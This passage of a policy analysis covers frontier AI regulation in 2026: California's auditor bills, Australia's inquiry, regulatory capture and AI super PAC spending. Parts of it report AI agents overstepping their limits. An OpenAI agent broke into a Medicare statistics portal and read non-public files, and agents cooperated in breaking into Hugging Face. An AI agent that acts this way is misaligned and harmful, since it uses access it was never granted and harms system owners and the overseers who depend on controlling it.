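The committee, by then renamed, called in November for a separate regulator with power to demand independent checks, pause risky training and stop releases. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. It makes sense to separate the testers from the regulator, because engineers will probably talk more freely to people who can't fine their employer. But if the regulator could not compel access, a company could still refuse an unwelcome test.

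### California's private verifiers

Governments can also leave most of the testing to private organisations and decide which of them to trust. California did this on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organisations", which developers may hire but do not have to. The agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028, along with procedures for suspending a verifier over, for example, a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the company under assessment pay the verifier at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

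A favourable finding has only a modest legal effect. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could present the audit as evidence that it was careful, but the injured person could still win. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, so the courts will have to decide how much its result matters.

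The Senate's analysts name Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, as the bill's source (Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026)). In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means proposing the idea, helping to draft the text and gathering support. Earlier versions of the bill went much further. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification by a private body might originally have protected developers in lawsuits. A later version would have created a state commission to set minimum standards and stricter ones based on best practice, according to a committee paper from the California State Assembly.

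The final text has no commission and no such protection. It passed the Assembly by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate by 37 to 0. The bill took 565 days from introduction to signature. The cuts probably made the large majorities easier to win, but they left a law that requires almost nothing of developers. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It may be the first state system for recognising AI verifiers, but Illinois had made yearly audits compulsory two months earlier.

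The second bill, AB 1405, regulates auditors more widely. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must join a public registry and pay a yearly fee. Auditors may not audit companies in which they have a financial stake. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Registration does not certify expertise, which designation under SB 813 is meant to do.

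An earlier version of California's bill AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them only during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer can therefore start negotiating the day after signing a favourable report. American law is stricter about audits of company accounts. Since 2002, if someone who worked on a public company's audit becomes its chief executive or finance chief, their former accounting firm has had to wait a year before auditing the company again.

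The table compares these checks with the compulsory audit in Illinois:

| | Who decides on access | Who pays | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | The developer | Taxpayers | Advice to the company and government |
| Verifier under SB 813 | The developer | Usually the developer | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | State law | The developer | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report |

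### Can a paid auditor be honest?

Supporters of private verification argue, with good reason, that few governments can match what AI companies pay, while private verifiers can hire specialists and improve their tests without waiting for a legislature to vote. Faster updates matter because, at their recent rate of growth, AI models' time horizons would increase about 15-fold in the 479 days between the signing of SB 813 and the agency's deadline.

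An auditor who wants to be hired again may avoid upsetting the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit, although true levels were usually higher.

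For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one helped. It still suggests that SB 813's ban on fees tied to results is too weak by itself, since letting companies choose their own auditors seems to have been enough to distort the reports in Gujarat. California could assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a fund financed by developers. Checking the verifiers' accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could return and measure the smoke. For a frontier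 model, a second team would need the same access as the first and an agreed test.

California has until 2028 to identify such tests, and the Illinois audits begin the day that deadline expires, so the first Illinois auditors may start without them. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, and Citizen Portal reports that its representative called the bill "premature" because auditors still lacked objective standards. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audits of company accounts. Accounting standards developed over decades alongside the profession, so waiting for complete standards could delay the regulation of AI auditors for a long time.

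### What the Medicare inquiry exposed

Investigators without legal power can still discover things a company has missed or withheld. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack showed how far the agents had cooperated. No binding decision can be clearly attributed to the report, because the European Commission would have had reason to question OpenAI without it.

The attack also led OpenAI to search its old training records, where it found a break-in that nobody else had noticed. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

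OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added nine days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in Parliament in November at a senator's request.

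Both Houses had already created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before the public knew of the breach. The opposition proposed the committee and the government agreed (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). At a hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He appeared in place of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had declined to attend (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

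OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's Parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). This admission was probably the most useful result of the hearings, because it showed legislators that Australia would learn of the next breach only if the company chose to disclose it or the victim noticed it.

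On 12 October the committee sent its early recommendations to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. On 10 November he announced a new AI safety regulator, compulsory incident reports and independent evaluation of frontier models. He also accepted every recommendation of a separate government review of the breach, including one to consider changing the criminal law. The government had not yet said how large the penalties would be, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

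None of this was law by early December, and the government planned to introduce its bill in 2027. OpenAI had faced no penalty. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The inquiry also didn't prompt the decision to legislate. On 15 July, two months before the government learned of the breach, Albanese promised to pass mandatory AI standards by early 2027 (The New Daily, 2026). But Webb and colleagues noted in August that he had not said who would have to follow them. By November the standards covered frontier developers and included a duty to report incidents. The breach, the government's review and the committee all added pressure for these changes, and the dates don't show which mattered most.

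### Evaluators inside the companies

The Australian committee made 46 recommendations in its final report. One idea was to place outside evaluators inside frontier developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and work, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Because most frontier training takes place abroad, the committee suggested developers could meet the requirement through a network of AI safety institutes in different countries.

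An embedded evaluator could see how a company uses an unreleased model and might notice an escape before managers had decided whether to report it. In the Medicare case, an evaluator might have shortened Australia's four-week wait between OpenAI's discovery and its email. But this access is useful to the public only if the evaluator may report what she finds, and METR could report only part of what it found in its review at Anthropic. A law could set out what an evaluator must tell the regulator and give the company a say only over what the public sees.

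The committee also wanted to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its mandatory reports to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still impose penalties if they established the facts independently. This should encourage prompt reports, but it would give a careless company some protection when its own report was the only evidence. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for frontier AI, since outsiders have little chance of discovering an incident.

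### Sponsors, unions and employees

Safety groups have had most success when they offered a legislator draft text for a bill. The youth organisation Encode co-sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills, and the second became law. Fathom's bill also passed, although the legislature removed much of what made it ambitious. Groups that contribute expertise can also benefit from the bills they support. BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, supported AB 1405, which will restrict who may sell them. The company says its chief executive testified that the bill would strengthen trust in AI audits (BABL AI). A registry of auditors may do that, and it may also keep out cheaper competitors.

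Trade associations have more often lost the vote, but on bills amended in their favour. CalChamber opposed AB 1405, and the legislature passed it after postponing the registry by two years and shortening the ban on auditors going to work for companies they have audited. These changes made the bill easier for business to accept, though the record does not show that CalChamber's opposition caused them.

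Unions have had less visible effect on frontier bills. After the AFL-CIO objected to the preemption clause in Congress, the sponsors narrowed the clause but made it permanent. Unions have concentrated more on AI at work. The California Labor Federation sponsored SB 7, which would have required human review when an employer relied mainly on software in deciding to discipline or fire a worker. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it.

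Employees of AI companies know things that other campaigners don't, but officials do not always follow their advice. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and he vetoed it three weeks later. Another letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asked companies to provide an anonymous way to report dangers and not to punish people for reporting them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do both, though only for some employees. The letter may not have influenced the law, because Wiener had already been working on whistleblower protection.

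Testimony seems to have worked better in Britain. The Commons committee heard from former employees about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking out, and it listed weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identified in British law. Ministers have not yet acted on that part of its report.

### Agreement or more objections?

Mediating organisations have no formal veto, so adding one does not make a law harder to pass in the way that a second chamber can. Instead, they change what the veto players know and want. For example, a union can persuade a governor that a bill is too weak while a trade association persuades him that it is too strict. SB 813 suggests that legislators often deal with such conflicting pressure by removing the clauses that attract objections until almost everyone can vote for what remains.

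Australia has held similar inquiries under different conditions. A Senate committee on AI reported in late 2024, and the government took about a year and a half to respond, until April 2026. When the new joint committee sent its letter in October 2026, the government answered in 29 days. More organisations were involved the second time, including the team reviewing the breach, but they worked in parallel. The joint committee also had a deadline of 30 November, and the government already intended to introduce a bill.

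The number of organisations therefore seems to matter less than whether a government is ready to use their work. If it isn't, an inquiry can delay a law, because ministers can say they are waiting for its report. Legislators can reduce the delay by setting the date of the vote in advance and asking for technical advice while they draft the bill. They would still have to give small groups enough time to respond, because a short consultation favours companies and associations with full-time lobbyists.

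## How the small number of AI companies affects legislation

A frontier AI law applies to very few companies, each with a lot of money at stake. That can hinder legislation, because a handful of rich companies can organise against a bill much more easily than millions of citizens can organise to support it. It can also help, because legislators can write rules for a handful of companies without affecting the rest of the economy, and the companies may not all want the same rules.

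### How few companies there are

No government publishes a list of the companies above its regulatory thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI very probably meet both the training compute and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53. Microsoft and Amazon meet the revenue threshold and may meet the compute threshold. New York's registration requirement should give officials a more reliable count in 2027.

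The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more models each year. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4 above it at the end of 2023, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models. The number of companies grew more slowly because the leading developers had each trained several.

Computing power is also concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems, which hold perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Companies owned 80% of the computing power in the dataset by March 2025, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the dataset's total was in the United States and 15% in China. Start-ups can rent computing power, but few governments could train a frontier model on their own machines if they disliked the companies' terms.

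### The advantages of being few

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a weaker law would save each of five AI developers $200 million a year and cost each of 100 million households $20 a year. The households would lose $2 billion in total, twice what the developers gained. But a $50 million campaign for the law would be worth paying for by any one developer, even if the other four contributed nothing. No household would have reason to spend more than $20 opposing it, and each could hope that others would do the work.

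Companies can influence governments without campaigning. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom pointed out that voters judge governments by jobs and growth, while private companies decide where to invest. Ministers will therefore worry about how a company might react before any lobbyist contacts them. Governments also depend on frontier developers for access to models, as Britain does for testing, and increasingly for software used in public services, so a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on.

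Lindblom's argument is hard to test because observers can't easily tell whether ministers dropped a bill for fear of losing investment or never wanted it. The threat of withdrawal is also stronger in some places than in others. A developer would lose little by delaying a release in Britain, but it could hardly abandon California, where most of the leading American companies have their headquarters and staff.

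Developers have information that legislators need, such as how they train their models and how much safety tests cost. To find out whether a proposed requirement is practical, legislators must often ask the developers who would have to comply with it.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) suggests that these advantages matter most when voters aren't paying attention. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters ignored the subject, because politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Once the public cared, politicians had a reason to overrule them. On this theory, companies should have the most influence in places few voters watch, such as the committee writing the EU's AI standards, and the least in an election about AI.

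### Google and Meta in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. In *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, Kausche and Weiss studied the role of Google and Meta in the making of this law from January 2020 to October 2022. They used process tracing, which involves working out what evidence a theory predicts at each step and then looking for it. The 214 documents they examined included notes of lobby meetings, some obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

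At first, nearly everyone in Brussels, including the companies, said they wanted stricter rules. The platforms mainly worried about becoming liable for what their users posted. A directive from 2000 generally protected them from this, and officials were considering whether to change it. Google and Meta offered to accept "responsibility" instead, a term with no clear legal meaning. They argued that liability would make them delete lawful posts and would deter new services. Google had 13 meetings about the act with representatives of the two commissioners in charge, and Meta had 11. In a leaked strategy paper, Google proposed to "increase pushback" against one of the commissioners, Thierry Breton.

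The final act kept the exemption from liability. Lawmakers had also discussed banning all targeted advertising, but the act bans it only for children, and only if the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a child. Platforms do not have to find out whether a user is a child. The largest platforms assess their own risks and choose their own auditors. The Commission had about 123 full-time staff for enforcement, while Meta and TikTok each had more than 1,000 people working on compliance.

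Kausche and Weiss call this "weak" regulatory capture, meaning that the companies shifted the law towards their own interests but the public was still better off than before. The sequence of events fits their account, but officials may instead have kept the exemption because they found the free-speech argument convincing. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which often oppose the platforms, also wanted to keep it. The act still allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission used it to fine X €120 million in December 2025.

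Several features of the act reappear in American frontier AI laws. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and in Illinois they will choose their own auditors. But Google and Meta had two advantages that frontier developers lack. They had regulated themselves for 20 years before the act, and the public paid little attention during its two years of drafting.

### Why few companies can be easier to regulate

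With few companies to supervise, regulators also have few inspections to do. The EU's AI Office had 38 people on its AI safety team in July 2026. If the team supervised eight developers of the most advanced models, it would have almost five specialists for each. It could do very little to supervise the thousands of businesses that use AI in recruitment.

High compute thresholds also remove many potential opponents. A shopkeeper who would oppose a law like Colorado's, which regulates high-risk uses of AI, has no reason to lobby against one that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

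A third advantage is that rival companies can contradict each other. After Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it was harder for other developers to tell California legislators that the bill's requirements were unworkable. This helps only where the companies' interests differ. They all want to keep training more capable models, so none of them is likely to argue for a limit that would stop them all.

### Two networks of donors

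Those differences led to two rival networks of super PACs in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025, wants light AI rules and one national framework that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI, each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The larger figure includes money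 raised by affiliated groups, one of which is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart created Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta started its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI rules. Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*).

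The contest was only roughly the war between OpenAI and Anthropic that journalists often described. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Anthropic gave company money but barred the nonprofit from spending it on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This restriction has limited effect if the gifts free other donors' money for campaigns. The networks' programmes also overlap. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office calls their differences "far more nuanced" than being for or against regulation, since both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over whether federal law should override state law.

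### What they spent and what they won

NDTV Profit reported that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. They included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time of the report.

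Other published totals differ, mostly because they count different things. Stan gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, a figure from Citation Needed's tracker of House and Senate races. The tracker counts only what super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission as independent spending for or against candidates. The networks' own totals are probably higher because they also include state races, such as Florida's election for governor, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million, and perhaps issue advertising.

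Reported spending on single races varies in the same way. The largest sum in the general election went to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports over $2 million from the network's Republican arm, American Mission. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports $4.8 million because it includes spending by a linked committee, Building the Future. For the most contested primary, that of Alex Bores in New York, Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* gives a higher total than later reports do.

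| Subject | Published figures | Probable reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| All spending | About $117 million (the two totals in NDTV Profit) or $79 million (Stan) | The lower figure leaves out state races and some other spending |
| Support for Bores | $19 million (Rogelberg) or about $15 million (Stan) | The higher figure covers all groups in favour of AI safety, the lower one only Public First |
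| Support for Graham | Over $2 million (Daily Caller News Foundation), over $4.1 million (NDTV Profit) or $4.8 million (UA.News) | The lowest figure covers one committee and the highest covers two, while the middle one may be an incomplete count |

These sums are modest by the standards of American politics. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections. Counts of AI super PAC money exclude that spending, but it may still influence how a president or senator who owes Musk a favour acts on an AI bill.

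### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

The defeat of Bores, who wrote a frontier AI law, shows little about what money can do, although Leading the Future could claim it as a victory. Rogelberg reports that observers already expected Lasher to win and that he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. With Bloomberg's money added to Leading the Future's, the two sides were about equal, with $18 million against Bores and $15 million to $19 million for him. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and told both sides' donors in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them.

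The spending may have been meant more to influence other politicians than to win the seat. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that it was partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes a similar view, that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law but other candidates would notice what happened to him. There is no way to count the legislators who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill, but many in both parties did sponsor one after the OpenAI agents' break-in the next month.

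The campaign also caused problems for its donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit. Another large donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These win rates alone don't show whose money had more effect, because that depends on how many of each group's candidates would have won without it.

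If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and the other eight had even chances, 42 would be expected to win without the network's help, one more than actually did. The real odds are unknown, but the network did favour probable winners. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that it backed front-runners and incumbents in the primaries, including Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Sledge calculated five days before the vote that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

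The national swing to the Democrats also distorts the results. Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. An AI group that happened to back more Democrats would have looked more persuasive that year, regardless of what was in its advertisements.

An effect is more likely in primaries, because few people vote in them and many do not know the candidates. In Texas, American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising on behalf of Chris Gober, who won a crowded Republican primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That could well have helped him. But AI and cryptocurrency groups often lost in the March primaries in Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported.

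The advertisement for Gober did not mention AI directly. According to Gold, it called him a Trump conservative and referred to investment in American technology. This is close to what Culpepper's theory predicts. A company that cannot win a public argument about AI can still help elect a sympathetic candidate by campaigning on other issues, then approach him once the public has stopped paying attention.

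A winning candidate may still not do what the donors want. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate for governor whom Leading the Future supported, endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal safeguards.

Blocking a frontier AI law takes fewer allies than passing one, because ending debate in the Senate requires 60 votes and opponents need only 41 senators to prevent that. An industry that mainly wants to prevent or soften legislation has reason to donate to safe incumbents, who will still be in Congress when it wants to be heard. According to Rogelberg, Leading the Future benefits when Congress moves slowly, while Anthropic and Public First benefit when states act one by one.

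### What voters said

Polls seem to conflict on whether AI mattered to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote in post-election polling by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan.

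Both results can be right. Buchanan seems to have asked people to pick what mattered most, and hardly anyone puts AI above the cost of living. NBC asked them to rate one issue, and a voter can call many issues major. The NBC question was also about data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* did find that opposition to a nearby data centre was linked to thinking AI would do more harm than good. But neither poll asked about tests or audits of frontier models.

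Buchanan's respondents named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug makers, as industries the Democrats should crack down on. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, according to Gold. Voters who hold these views will probably forgive a legislator for supporting a frontier AI law, and may not notice if a committee weakens it.

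The elections only partly remove the companies' advantages. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said after the vote that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than they feared pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. That fear should help a bill reach a vote. But voters will pay far less attention to how the bill defines an incident or who chooses the auditor, and these are the provisions that New York's governor and California's legislators softened. The small number of AI companies seems to affect what frontier AI laws require more than whether legislatures pass them.

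### Why ask for regulation?

While Brockman was funding a campaign for light regulation, his company, OpenAI, asked Congress for binding rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the federal blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June, builds on the laws of California and New York and the Illinois bill. It would also require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's testing centre, before their public release. That goes further than the voluntary review President Trump ordered on the same day.

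The blueprint also differs in important ways from stricter bills, including SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed:

| | OpenAI's blueprint | SB 1047 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year | Every year, and the largest developers must also prove their precautions are adequate |
| Power to stop a release | None, the government only evaluates and recommends | Ban on releases with an unreasonable risk, enforceable in court | Emergency orders by the secretary of commerce |
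| Incidents to report | Those involving deployed models | Failures of control that raise the risk of critical harm, among others | Any loss of control of a frontier model, among others |
| State laws on the same risks | Overridden | Does not apply | Overridden on audits, incident reports and transparency |

Under the blueprint, a developer could release a model against CAISI's advice if it published the findings and its response. It could also release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint limited incident reports to deployed products, which looks unfortunate in hindsight because OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face the following month.

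Anthropic is more willing to let state laws stand. The group it funds opposes federal attempts to freeze these laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them, according to WYSU (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic proposed national transparency rules for the largest developers. Both companies told Australia's Parliament in 2026 that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches.

One explanation is that the companies mean what they say. A developer that fears an accident also fears that a careless rival will cause one, and only a law can bind the rival. OpenAI's proposal would place burdens on OpenAI itself, including audits and the publication of unflattering test results. Its employees' anger over the Bores campaign suggests that at least some of them want regulation. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is stronger evidence, because it came while the bill was still before the legislature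 and most of the industry's trade associations opposed it.

OpenAI's wish to override state laws better explains the form of its request. By June three state legislatures had passed frontier laws, and a fourth state could have revived SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. A federal law at about the level of SB 53 that barred states from passing their own frontier laws would protect developers from that risk. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because states try out rules that Congress then adopts, but such a law would end the states' experiments on frontier safety. The Next Web (2026) found that the whole industry's central demand was a single national framework, including among people who want very light rules.

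Critics of regulation suspect a third motive, that large companies welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Compliance that costs $10 million takes 2% of revenue from a company with $500 million a year, but only 0.05% from one with $20 billion. The usual thresholds weaken this argument because they exempt small start-ups from most duties, and OpenAI warns in its blueprint against "locking today's industry structure into law". A mid-sized developer just above the threshold would be at a greater disadvantage, as might one waiting for CAISI to test its model. Under the blueprint, a waiting developer could sell its model to the public once the deadline had passed, but federal agencies could not use the model until someone had evaluated it.

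A company can have several of these motives at once, and legislators do not have to settle which is strongest. They can accept the duties a company offers and decide separately whether to override state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would test the companies' motives because it sets national duties and leaves states free to go further. A developer that mainly wants its competitors to be careful has good reason to support the bill, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws will ask for the old preemption clause to be restored.
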